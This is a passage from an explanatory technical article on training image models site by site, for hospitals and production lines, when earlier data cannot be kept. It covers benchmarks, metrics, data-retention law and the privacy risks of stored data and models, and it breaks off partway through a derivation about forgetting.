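# Making models work at new hospitals and production lines when earlier training data cannot be kept

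## The setting: training on one site after another, then use at an unseen site

In continual domain generalisation, a developer trains one model on data from several sites in turn, loses access to most or all of each site's data before the next site's arrives, and then uses the finished model at a site that supplied no training data. A *site* (usually called a "domain" in the technical literature) is any source whose data follow one distribution, such as a hospital, scanner, factory line or production lot. A *domain shift* is a difference between the distributions of two sites, for example a darker tissue stain or a different mix of patients. Source sites supply labelled training data, and the target site is where the finished model is used.

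The problem combines two research areas that developed separately. Continual learning is training on data that arrive in sequence, and the main problem it addresses is forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier data after training on later data. Domain generalisation is building models for places absent from the training data. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that researchers usually test continual-learning methods only on the sites used in training, while methods for generalising to new sites assume access to all the source data at the same time. A hospital group bound by privacy rules, or a factory without room to store every image, needs a method that works at new sites without access to all the source data at once.

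### Tumour patches and silicon wafers

Camelyon17 is a set of microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes it as 455,954 colour patches of 96 × 96 pixels from five hospitals. The model must decide whether the central 32 × 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and according to earlier work cited in *WILDS*, staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in similar datasets.

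The benchmark's own split uses three hospitals for training, a fourth for validation and a fifth for testing. The training hospitals provide 302,436 patches from 30 slides, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), and the test hospital provides 85,054 patches. Janetzky and colleagues instead train their model on four hospitals one after another, with about 340,000 patches in all, and use the fifth hospital as the target.

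*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a run in which an image network trained from scratch on three hospitals reached 96.6% accuracy on held-out patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals in the dataset. Forgetting played no part, because the network had all three hospitals' data at once. The size of the drop doesn't depend on the dataset alone. In Janetzky and colleagues' experiments, even plain fine-tuning, which means training on one hospital after another with no protection against forgetting, averaged 86.9% at the fifth hospital. Their network had already learned from a large collection of everyday photographs and also trained on a fourth hospital, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

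The industrial example is WM-811K, a collection of 811,457 wafer maps. A wafer is a disc of silicon that carries many copies of a chip, called dies, and a wafer map is a grid that marks each position as empty, working or failed. Failed dies often form a pattern that can suggest the cause. *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (2026) links a ring of failures around the whole edge to faulty temperature regulation, and a cluster in the centre to irregular radio-frequency operation or unusual liquid flow. Experts labelled 172,950 of the maps as either one of eight failure patterns or "none". Of these, only 25,519 show a pattern, according to *Advanced Clustering Framework for Semiconductor Image Analytics Integrating Deep TDA* (2025), so about 85% are labelled "none".

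The maps come from some 46,393 production lots, which are batches of wafers that go through the factory together. Janetzky and colleagues grouped the lots into four source sites and a separate fifth group as the target. The example therefore tests a change of production lot, which is narrower than a change of factory. Splitting by lot makes sense because wafers in one lot resemble each other. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) warns that if a random split put wafers from the same lot in both halves, a model could benefit from patterns specific to that lot.

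Even so, splitting the data by lot does not guarantee that the test maps are new. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (2026) reports that the training and test sets supplied with the dataset share no lots but do share exact copies of some wafer maps. Janetzky and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates from their own lot-based split, so some of their target maps may be identical to maps from the source sites.

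### What the model minimises at each step

Write $D_1, \dots, D_k$ for the source sites in order of training and $D_t$ for the target site. Source site $s$ holds $n_s$ labelled examples $(x_i^s, y_i^s)$, where $x$ is an image and $y$ its label. All sites share one label set $\{1, \dots, C\}$, with $C = 2$ for Camelyon17 and $C = 9$ for WM-811K. The model $h$ has two parts. A feature extractor $f_\theta$ turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier $g_\omega$ turns the features into a label, so that $h(x) = g_\omega(f_\theta(x))$. The symbols $\theta$ and $\omega$ stand for the weights that training adjusts. At site $s$ the developer solves

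$$\min_{\theta,\omega} \; \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} L\big(h(x_i^s;\theta,\omega),\, y_i^s\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability.

Training at site $s$ starts from the weights that training at site $s-1$ produced. Beyond that starting point, nothing in the formula refers to earlier sites, so nothing keeps the weights close to values that worked there. Running this minimisation site after site, with no addition, is plain fine-tuning, the usual lower baseline. The usual reference at the other end is joint training, which puts every source site into one sum:

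$$\min_{\theta,\omega} \; \sum_{s=1}^{k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_s} L\big(h(x_i^s;\theta,\omega),\, y_i^s\big).$$

The target site appears in neither formula. Joint training prevents forgetting, but the network that lost 18 and 29 points at new hospitals was trained jointly. A method for continual domain generalisation has to address both forgetting and the drop in performance at unseen sites.

Papers differ in how strictly they restrict access to data from earlier sites. Janetzky and colleagues allow a replay buffer, a small store of real samples from earlier sites that the developer mixes into later training. The buffer holds up to 5,000 images on Camelyon17 and WM-811K. Buffer-free methods keep no real samples, and a good result with a buffer is not evidence that the same method would work without one.

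Tuning can also loosen the limit on keeping earlier data. Janetzky and colleagues set aside 20% of each source site's data for validation and used it to choose the learning rate and other settings. This rightly keeps the target site's data out of the choice. But if hospital 1 had to delete its data after the model trained on it, its validation images would be gone before anyone could compare finished models.

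### Neighbouring settings

Several research problems look similar and differ in what data a method may use, and when.

| Setting | Training data | Data from the target site before or during use | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | All source sites at once | None | Usually the same at every site |
| Domain adaptation | Source sites, plus target data | Unlabelled or sparsely labelled data, during training | Usually the same |
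| Test-time adaptation | Source data, before deployment | Unlabelled test images, singly or in small batches | Usually the same |
| Domain-incremental learning | One site at a time | Not applicable: the test covers the training sites | Same at every step |
| Class-incremental learning | One group of classes at a time | Not applicable: the test covers all classes so far | New at each step |
| Task-incremental learning | One task at a time | Not applicable: the test names the task | Depend on the task |
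| Continual domain generalisation | One source site at a time | None | Same at every site |

The three "incremental" terms come from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), whose scheme is based on whether the model is told, at test time, which part of the sequence an input belongs to. In task-incremental learning it is told, so a developer could avoid forgetting by training a separate network for each hospital, but this would not help at an unseen hospital, for which no network exists. In domain-incremental learning the model is not told where an image came from and does not need this information, since the possible answers are the same everywhere. In class-incremental learning the model must in effect identify the origin as well, because different steps introduced different classes, and it must distinguish between classes that never appeared together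 in training.

In continual domain generalisation, models are trained as in domain-incremental learning and tested as in domain generalisation. With the Camelyon17 sequence, the test uses patches from hospital 5, whereas a domain-incremental test would use further patches from hospitals 1 to 4.

The line between generalisation and adaptation is a practical one. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, observe that most work on new sites assumes unlabelled samples from the target, and they use the word "proactive" for the case with no such samples. A hospital that can collect a few hundred unlabelled slides before switching a model on has a domain adaptation problem, which may well be easier. Test-time adaptation asks for less preparation, but the model then keeps changing after deployment. (Continual test-time adaptation extends this to a target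 whose data drift over time. Despite the name, the sequence there lies on the target side and carries no labels.)

The title phrase of *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is also easy to misread. It refers to a sequence in which every step brings new classes, and all the training images for a step come from a single domain. The model must then recognise every class in every domain met so far. If hospital A supplied only images of one disease and hospital B only images of another, the test would include the first disease as it looks on hospital B's scanner. An "unseen" domain in the paper's main comparison may therefore be one the model has already met, with other classes. The accuracy figures mix the difficulty of a new site with the difficulty of telling apart classes from different steps, so they don't carry over to Camelyon17 or WM-811K, where the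 classes stay fixed.

### Scoring one site

Accuracy (the share of correct answers) is a reasonable score for Camelyon17, whose classes are balanced, but not for WM-811K. A program that answered "none" for every WM-811K wafer would be right about 85% of the time and would never find a fault.

Researchers therefore often use macro F1. For each class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's "$c$" answers that are correct, and recall $Q_c$ is the share of true $c$ examples that the model finds. The F1 score of the class combines the two, and macro F1 is the plain average over classes:

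$$F1_c = \frac{2 P_c Q_c}{P_c + Q_c}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} F1_c.$$

A rare scratch pattern then counts as much as the very large "none" class. The program that always outputs "none" gets an F1 of about 0.92 for that class and, by the usual convention, 0 for the other eight, so its macro F1 is about 0.10.

Much work in medical imaging asks the model for an outline, pixel by pixel, of an organ or a lesion. The standard measure there is the Dice score. If $A$ is the set of pixels that the model marks and $B$ the set that an expert marked,

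$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the model marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 80, and 60 pixels are common to both, the Dice score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80) = 120/180, or about 0.67. For a single image and a single structure, Dice equals the F1 score of the marked class, with pixels as the examples.

### The accuracy table

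A sequence of sites needs more than one number. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a table that most later work has adopted in some form. After training on site $i$, the researcher tests the model on every site $j$ and writes the accuracy into cell $R_{i,j}$. (Macro F1 or Dice can take the place of accuracy.) Here is a table with invented numbers for three sites and a two-class problem like Camelyon17, in per cent:

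| | Test on site 1 | Test on site 2 | Test on site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on site 1 | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| After training on site 2 | 85 | 94 | 72 |
| After training on site 3 | 80 | 88 | 96 |

The diagonal (95, 94, 96) gives the accuracy on each site right after the model trains on it. Cells below the diagonal give the accuracy on sites from earlier in training, and cells above it give the accuracy on sites the model has not yet trained on. The bottom row gives the final model's accuracy on each site, and its average, here 88, is the average accuracy that papers most often report.

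Backward transfer compares the bottom row with the diagonal. For each site except the last, take the final accuracy, subtract the accuracy right after that site's own training, and average:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\big(R_{k,i} - R_{i,i}\big) = \frac{(80-95)+(88-94)}{2} = -10.5.$$

The model has forgotten some of what it learned, losing an average of 10.5 points at the two earlier sites. A positive backward transfer would mean that later training had helped at earlier sites. In a real experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated to a different angle. Backward transfer was −8 points with one pass over each set and −40 with five, because longer training on each angle did more damage to performance on the others.

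Forward transfer uses the cells just above the diagonal. It takes the accuracy on each site immediately before its turn and subtracts $b_i$, the accuracy of an untrained network on that site, which is about 50 when there are two balanced classes:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=2}^{k}\big(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\big) = \frac{(70-50)+(72-50)}{2} = 21.$$

To fill in the table, you need a test set from every site at every stage. Researchers using a public dataset have these, but a hospital group that has deleted hospital 1's images can no longer compute the first column unless hospital 1 keeps its own test set and runs each later model on it.

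### One name, several formulas

Papers use the terms "forward transfer" and "backward transfer" for different calculations. For forward transfer, *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) averages every cell above the diagonal and subtracts no baseline. On the invented table, this gives (70 + 60 + 72)/3, or about 67, compared with 21 from the original formula. Its backward transfer averages the change after every step, instead of only at the end, and comes to −10.3. The paper then splits backward transfer into separate scores for "remembering" and improvement, each between 0 and 1.

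*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) keeps the original definition of backward transfer but redefines forward transfer as the accuracy on a site right after training on it, minus the accuracy of a separate model trained on that site alone. If the separate models scored 93 and 95 on sites 2 and 3 of the invented table, forward transfer would be 1. This version measures whether training on earlier sites helps the model learn a new one. It does not measure how well the model would work at an unseen hospital, because the model is never tested on a site before being trained on it.

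The choice of measure can change the finding. *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023) reports that less forgetting goes with worse forward transfer when transfer is measured by accuracy right after learning, but with better forward transfer under the paper's preferred measure.

Papers also differ in the sign and reference point they use. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which reverses the sign of backward transfer, so lower is better and the value for the invented table is +10.5. It also reports forgetting, the drop from the best accuracy ever reached on a site. Both measures give the same value for this table. If accuracy on site 1 had risen to 97 after training on site 2, forgetting would be 11.5, but negative backward transfer would still be 10.5.

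Janetzky and colleagues state that negative backward transfer means forgetting, yet they report positive values for plain fine-tuning on all six of their datasets, including 6.5 points on Camelyon17 and 25.5 on a set of corrupted photographs. Taken at face value, these values mean that fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting forgot nothing. A reversed sign would make sense of the Camelyon17 results, where several replay methods have values between 2 and 5 and so would have forgotten less than plain fine-tuning. But on rotated digits, one replay method has 18.4 against 7.5 for plain fine-tuning, so it would have forgotten more, which would be odd. The paper gives no formula for backward transfer that would settle the question, so these figures are best left out of any argument about forgetting.

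### Why accuracy at seen sites is not enough

The problem is about $R_{k,t}$, the accuracy of the finished model at the target site, which none of these measures includes. Recording it requires another column in the table, for a site the model never trains on. The original forward transfer comes closest, since it uses tests on sites the model hadn't yet trained on. But it averages over unfinished models. In the example, the 70 comes from a model trained on one site and the 72 from a model trained on two.

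Accuracy at the source sites is a poor guide to accuracy at an unseen site. In Janetzky and colleagues' Camelyon17 experiments, three methods with replay buffers all scored 95.4% at the four source hospitals but 86.9%, 90.3% and 91.7% at the fifth. The exact order at the fifth hospital is uncertain, since each method had only three runs and standard errors were as high as 2.7 points. On their forest-cover data, where the sites are wilderness areas, one method scored higher than another at the source sites (81.5% against 63.2%) but lower at the target site (37.7% against 45.2%). The source-site figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers measured them on the training images. They had used the held-out images to choose settings and did not want to report scores on those.

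*Accuracy on the Line*, however, argues that accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data are strongly correlated across many models, so a model that does better at its source sites will often do better elsewhere too. This correlation can help in choosing between models, but to find out how many points of accuracy a particular model will lose at a new hospital, somebody has to test it on a site that was not used in training.

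## What must be deleted, what may be kept, and what it reveals

A developer may lose access to hospital 1's images for three different reasons. The images may not leave the hospital, the developer may have to delete its copy after training, or the images may take up too much space. Papers on sequential training often merge these into one remark about privacy. Verma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification*, rule out stored examples partly because of "strict regulatory requirements", but name no rule. They then compare twelve methods that keep no samples, using public retinal scans that anyone may store. The best method reached 62.0% accuracy, against 90.8% for joint training. (The test was class-incremental, so the gap doesn't carry over to Camelyon17.)

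The reason earlier data cannot be kept determines which methods the developer can use. If hospital 1 keeps its images but may not send them out, it can still test every later model on them, or take part in training that leaves the images on site. If the developer has to delete its copy, it needs to know what it may keep instead. If the only problem is storage space, a small replay buffer is a good solution.

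### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identified or identifiable person. Under Article 5(1)(c), an organisation may use only the personal data that its purpose requires (data minimisation). Under Article 5(1)(e), it may keep them in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *How long should personal data be held* that the regulation sets no fixed retention periods. Once the purpose has ended and the organisation no longer needs the data, it must delete them unless another law requires it to keep them.

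How long a developer may keep images therefore depends largely on the purpose it has defined. If the purpose is to train a model on hospital 1, that purpose ends with the training run. If the purpose is to build one model that works across four hospitals, hospital 1's images arguably remain necessary until training on the fourth is complete. The developer would have to show that they are needed, and if a few thousand patches are enough to prevent forgetting, data minimisation counts against keeping the rest.

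The telecoms company Digi copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault and kept the copy after the work was done. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held (case C-77/21) that the storage limitation principle forbids keeping such a copy for longer than the tests and corrections require, even though Digi had collected the data lawfully. A training copy of hospital images is in a similar position.

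Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage when the data serve only scientific research, archiving or statistics and the organisation applies safeguards. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data-protection regulators, interprets this rule in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). It accepts storage for verifying results and for future projects, even after the original purpose has ended. The organisation does not need a full research plan, but it must name at least an area of research, because "generic" research is not a sufficient reason. It must also regularly review whether it still needs the data. Privately funded research can qualify if it is genuinely scientific. A hospital consortium studying tumour detection would probably qualify more easily than a company maintaining a finished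 product.

Research on patients must meet two further conditions. Article 89(1), quoted in PANELFIT's *Related articles and recitals*, requires researchers to work without identifying people wherever the research allows it. Health data also need an additional legal ground under Article 9, and member states may add their own limits. The claim that "privacy law forbids it" may therefore be true in a particular country, but the relevant rule is then often a national one that a paper could cite.

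Hospital 1 usually must keep the images even after the developer deletes its copy. German law, for example, requires doctors to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends. The assumption that earlier data are gone is therefore often true only of the developer's copy.

The EU is renegotiating parts of the GDPR, but none of the changes are law yet. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that their text would state expressly that developers may train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The member states would keep the present definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital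 Omnibus*. They also added safeguards to a proposed exception for sensitive data in AI development, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A clearer right to train on personal data would not by itself let developers keep the data longer.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, a newer EU regulation, treats moving data separately from keeping them. It entered into force in March 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*. Its rules on secondary use, meaning use beyond the patient's own care, apply from 26 March 2029, according to *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025) from SPMS, the Portuguese health ministry's shared-services body.

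Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, a public body in each member state will issue permits for using health data. Article 53 lists training and testing algorithms among the accepted purposes. The permit holder works inside a secure computing environment and may download only non-personal data. A permit can last ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more. The data in the environment must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry, but the public body may keep the "formula" for recreating the dataset.

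This arrangement strictly limits moving data but lets developers keep them for a long time. A developer whose permit covered five hospitals could in principle hold all their images in one environment for ten years and train on them jointly. The developer would then need sequential training only if one permit expired before the next began or if the hospitals' data sat in separate environments.

Article 69 offers a narrower route, which gives the applicant an anonymised statistical answer but no access to the data. A method that needs only the mean and covariance of a hospital's features might be able to use this route, if the access body agreed to compute them and accepted them as anonymous.

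### HIPAA in the United States

The HIPAA Privacy Rule governs how US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors use identifiable health information. It sets no period for keeping medical records. The US health department (HHS) states in *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent's health information* that providers may destroy records when state or other law permits.

A developer can keep images in two ways. The first is to de-identify them under section 164.514 of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, record numbers and full-face photographs, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. The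 Privacy Rule does not cover de-identified images, so HIPAA does not stop a developer from keeping them in a replay buffer indefinitely.

The second route is a limited data set, which may keep details such as dates and towns. The recipient must sign a data use agreement, must not identify or contact the people in the data, and must hold its subcontractors to the same terms (US National Institutes of Health, 2019).

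HIPAA's firm limits are narrower than the phrase "HIPAA forbids it" suggests. UCI Health, a Californian hospital system, tells its staff that the provision allowing researchers to look through records to prepare a study does not allow them to take protected information off the hospital's premises. When a company handles identifiable data on a hospital's behalf, section 164.504(e) requires their contract to provide for the return or destruction of the data when the contract ends, if feasible. That clause comes closest to the deletion that papers on sequential training assume, but the contract may end years after the training run.

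### Factories

Pictures of wafers and metal parts rarely concern identifiable people, so data-protection law seldom applies to them, but they can reveal confidential information. Wafer maps, for example, show how many chips on each wafer work, which a chip maker would not want competitors to know. EU and US law both protect such information as a trade secret, but only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. So a contract manufacturer that inspects parts for several customers may have promised to keep each customer's images apart, or to destroy them when an order ends.

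These limits are negotiable, since the customer can agree to retention. But they also lack the legal exit that anonymisation offers for patient data. Feature statistics from a production line contain nothing personal and may still reveal a secret. (The two kinds of limit can meet in a hospital. Under Article 52 of the Health Data Space regulation, the access body must protect trade secrets in health data, and must refuse access if it can't do so adequately.)

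The other industrial argument for not keeping data is its volume, which applies more to the raw camera stream than to training sets. A 12-megapixel greyscale camera that takes one picture per second produces about 1 TB a day before compression, but the labelled pictures a developer trains on are usually a small part of that. All 811,457 wafer maps in WM-811K would take only 3.3 GB if resized to 64 × 64 positions with one byte each, so an experiment on this dataset can only simulate a storage limit.

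### How much space each option takes

An uncompressed Camelyon17 patch takes 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 bytes, at one byte per colour value. The table assumes four source hospitals with 340,000 patches in total, 512 features per patch, and four bytes per feature or weight.

| What the developer keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every real patch | 340,000 × 27,648 bytes | 9.4 GB |
| Replay buffer of real patches | 5,000 × 27,648 bytes | 138 MB |
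| One synthetic patch per class and hospital | 8 × 27,648 bytes | 0.2 MB |
| Features of every patch | 340,000 × 512 × 4 bytes | 696 MB |
| Mean and covariance of the features, per hospital | 131,840 × 4 bytes | 0.5 MB |
| Image generator with 80 million weights | 80 million × 4 bytes | 320 MB |
| Weights of a ResNet-18, a common small image network | 11.7 million × 4 bytes | 47 MB |

The covariance has 512 × 512 entries, but it is symmetric, so the developer needs to store only 131,328 entries, plus 512 means. Keeping separate statistics for each class multiplies the storage needed. Four groups of production lots and nine wafer classes take about 19 MB. *WiMoT* (Yang, Cao and Chen, 2026), a method for recognising people's activities from Wi-Fi signals, stores statistics by class and site. Keeping only the 32 main directions of each covariance cut the memory to 6.4% of its original size and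 reduced accuracy by at most 0.49 points.

Storage space is a weak reason to avoid a buffer on these benchmarks, because the buffer of real patches is less than half the size of the generator that might replace it. Space matters more for whole slides, which a hospital has to keep if it wants to cut new patches later. The Camelyon slide collection has 1,399 slides and takes about 3 TB, or roughly 2 GB per slide.

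Comparisons between methods often ignore these differences. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that researchers count stored images and stored features inconsistently, and they propose one memory budget for all methods. In 138 MB, a developer could keep either 5,000 patches or the features of 67,500 patches.

### What studies have recovered from each

The table lists the items roughly in order of how directly they record individual patients, starting with the most direct. Every method keeps the model's weights, so any leakage from the weights adds to any leakage from the other items it stores.

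Real images reveal the most, even without names attached. Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it was right about 95.6% of the time. In *Re-identification from histopathology images*, Ganz and colleagues (2024) matched tissue slides to patients with F1 scores between 50% and 62% on three tumour collections. Such a match requires another image of the same patient, and a single 96-pixel patch shows far less than a slide, but a buffer does not protect the patients whose patches it keeps.

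Synthetic samples may still reveal private information, although papers often present them as safer. Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, keep one artificial image per class and describe this as preserving privacy. They make the image by model inversion, searching for an input that produces chosen features in the trained network. Model inversion is also the name of a family of privacy attacks, so making an image this way doesn't by itself ensure privacy. Dong and colleagues argued in *Privacy for Free* (2022) that condensing a dataset into a few synthetic images protects the people in it. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied the same year that the paper's theory and tests both had major flaws and gave no significant evidence of better privacy than a simple baseline. Their criticism doesn't show that condensed images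 leak badly, but it does mean that their privacy can't be assumed.

Images can be partly reconstructed from the features a network computes from them. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do this. It recovered colours and rough outlines even from the last layers, and more from earlier ones. Kumari, Reisenbüchler and colleagues, in *Continual Domain Incremental Learning for Privacy-aware Digital Pathology*, reason that their stored models of tissue features ensure privacy because they can't produce raw images. The models do output features rather than images, but Dosovitskiy and Brox's result shows that features can be used to reconstruct an approximate image. Kumari and colleagues' experiments measure accuracy and forgetting, and don't test the privacy claim.

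Means and covariances combine data from many patients, and in general no one can recover the original features from them, because countless sets of patches share the same mean and covariance. Small groups are the exception. If a class has only one example at a site, its mean is that example's features. Statistics can also reveal who is in a dataset without revealing anyone's image. Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that published averages of genetic variants could indicate whether a particular person had contributed to a study, and the NIH then withdrew such averages from open access. Their test needed a great many measurements per person. It is unclear whether 512 image features would be enough, but with thousands of patches from each patient it would be unwise to rule it out.

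Generators belong much nearer the top of the ranking than their form suggests, because they can output near-copies of training images. Carlini and colleagues (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, 2023) recovered about a hundred near-identical training pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They searched among the pictures that appeared most often in its training data, so the rate for an ordinary picture would be far lower. Medical datasets are smaller, which tends to make memorisation worse. Dar and colleagues (*Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*) classed about 37% of training images as memorised and about 69% of generated images as copies of a patient's data. An unprotected generator of this kind is hard to defend as a private replacement for a buffer.

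Researchers have extracted information about training data from weights alone in several ways, but the most striking results come from conditions unlike those of a tumour classifier. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. Each class was one person, so a typical image of the class was a picture of that person. The "tumour" class in Camelyon17 covers many patients, so a typical image of it would not resemble any particular patient's tissue. Haim and colleagues (2022) did reconstruct individual training images from the weights of a two-class network, but the network was small and trained on only a few hundred images.

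Membership inference only aims to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, but for a cancer dataset the answer may disclose a diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues (2017) tested it on models trained on shopping records, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their median accuracy was 94% for models trained with a Google service and 74% for those trained with an Amazon one. Carlini and colleagues (2022) argued that such averages mislead, because an attack that is barely better than chance overall can still identify a few people with near certainty. A hospital should therefore assess the risk to its most exposed patients as well as the average risk.

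Sequential training may reduce this exposure for early sites. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski et al., 2022) found that membership inference became less successful on examples a model had seen long before. If so, preventing a model from forgetting hospital 1 may also preserve traces of its patients, which creates some tension between retaining performance and protecting privacy. How closely the two kinds of retention are linked in medical imaging remains an open question.

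### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a training procedure produces. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

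A small $\varepsilon$ means the result would have been almost equally likely without the record, and $\delta$ allows a very small chance of exceeding the limit set by $\varepsilon$. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a record was in the data. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, nothing in the model can make the observer more than 73% sure. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a common choice in image experiments, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee is very weak. But the guarantee covers every possible attack, and real attacks usually do much worse. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller et al., 2024) found that even very large values of $\varepsilon$ stopped the reconstruction attacks it considered, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

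Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the standard method for training neural networks privately. At each training step, it caps each example's contribution to the update and adds random noise to the sum of the contributions. The noise lowers accuracy: on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 73% with $\varepsilon = 8$, against about 80% without noise. De and colleagues (2022) raised accuracy under private training to 81.4% with a larger network and better tuning, still well below what ordinary training achieves.

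Pretraining on public images narrows the gap. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) took a generator pretrained on everyday photographs and adapted it to Camelyon17 with differential privacy. A classifier trained on its synthetic patches reached 91.1% accuracy, against 96.5% for the best result with real patches. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) found that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups and classes, so detection of rare wafer defects may suffer most.

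Differential privacy does not specify what counts as one record, and for pathology this matters more than the choice of $\varepsilon$. The Camelyon17 training hospitals supply about 10,000 patches per slide, and each slide comes from one patient. If the guarantee is $\varepsilon = 1$ per patch, the $\varepsilon$ for a patient grows in proportion to the number of patches they contribute. A patient with 10,000 patches has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 10{,}000$, which provides effectively no privacy protection.

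Releasing the mean of a hospital's features takes far more noise if the guarantee must protect whole patients rather than single patches. If each patch's 512 features are scaled so that their overall length is at most 1, replacing one of about 85,000 patches moves the mean by at most 2/85,000. For $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta$ of one in a million, the noise needed per feature is roughly five times that amount, about 0.0001, which would do no harm. To protect patients, the hospital would first average the features within each patient. With ten patients, replacing one can move the mean by 2/10, and the noise rises to about 1 per feature, as large as the maximum length of the whole feature vector. A hospital would need thousands of patients to release a useful mean with this guarantee.

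Once a developer has trained on hospital 1's data with differential privacy and deleted the data, later training on other hospitals' data cannot weaken the guarantee for hospital 1's patients. Sequential training suits differential privacy in this respect, but a replay buffer removes the advantage because each further use of the stored patches uses up more of the privacy budget.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

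If a model still contains personal data, passing it from hospital 1 to hospital 2 also passes on that data, even if no images are transferred. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting a person's data from the model itself is insignificant for every person in the training data. The likelihood of queries revealing that data, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the technology available.

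National regulators decide case by case. They look at how the developer selected and reduced the training data, whether the training method limits overfitting, and whether it uses techniques such as differential privacy. No single factor is decisive. They also consider who can access the model, so one that only a hospital's staff can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download. The opinion sets no threshold, such as a maximum $\varepsilon$ or a maximum success rate for membership inference, so a developer can't calculate whether a model passes.

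By this standard, a tumour classifier trained on many patients and used inside a hospital group has a reasonable case, while a generator that reproduces patients' scans has almost none. The classifier's developer must document that case, and it would be prudent to test the model again after training at each site, because each new hospital's patients also influence the weights. If the weights still contain personal data, the EDPB expects regulators to consider whether a hospital receiving the model checked that the developer had used those data lawfully.

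The same question will probably arise under the Health Data Space from 2029. Permit holders may download only non-personal data, so a developer who wants to take a trained model out of the secure environment will presumably have to show that its weights are anonymous.

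## Why a model trained site by site fails at a new site

A model trained on one site after another can fail at a new site for two reasons. One is forgetting, where training on the current site changes weights the model needed for earlier sites. The other is shortcut learning, where the model relies on a cue, such as a scanner mark, that predicts the label at the source sites but not elsewhere.

### How training on one site undoes training on another

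Suppose training on site A has ended at weights $\theta_A$, where A's loss $L_A$ is at a minimum. Training on site B then moves the weights by some amount $\Delta$. The slope of $L_A$ is zero at the minimum, so for small moves the damage at A depends on the curvature:

$$L_A(\theta_A + \Delta) \approx L_A(\theta_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H_A\, \Delta.$$

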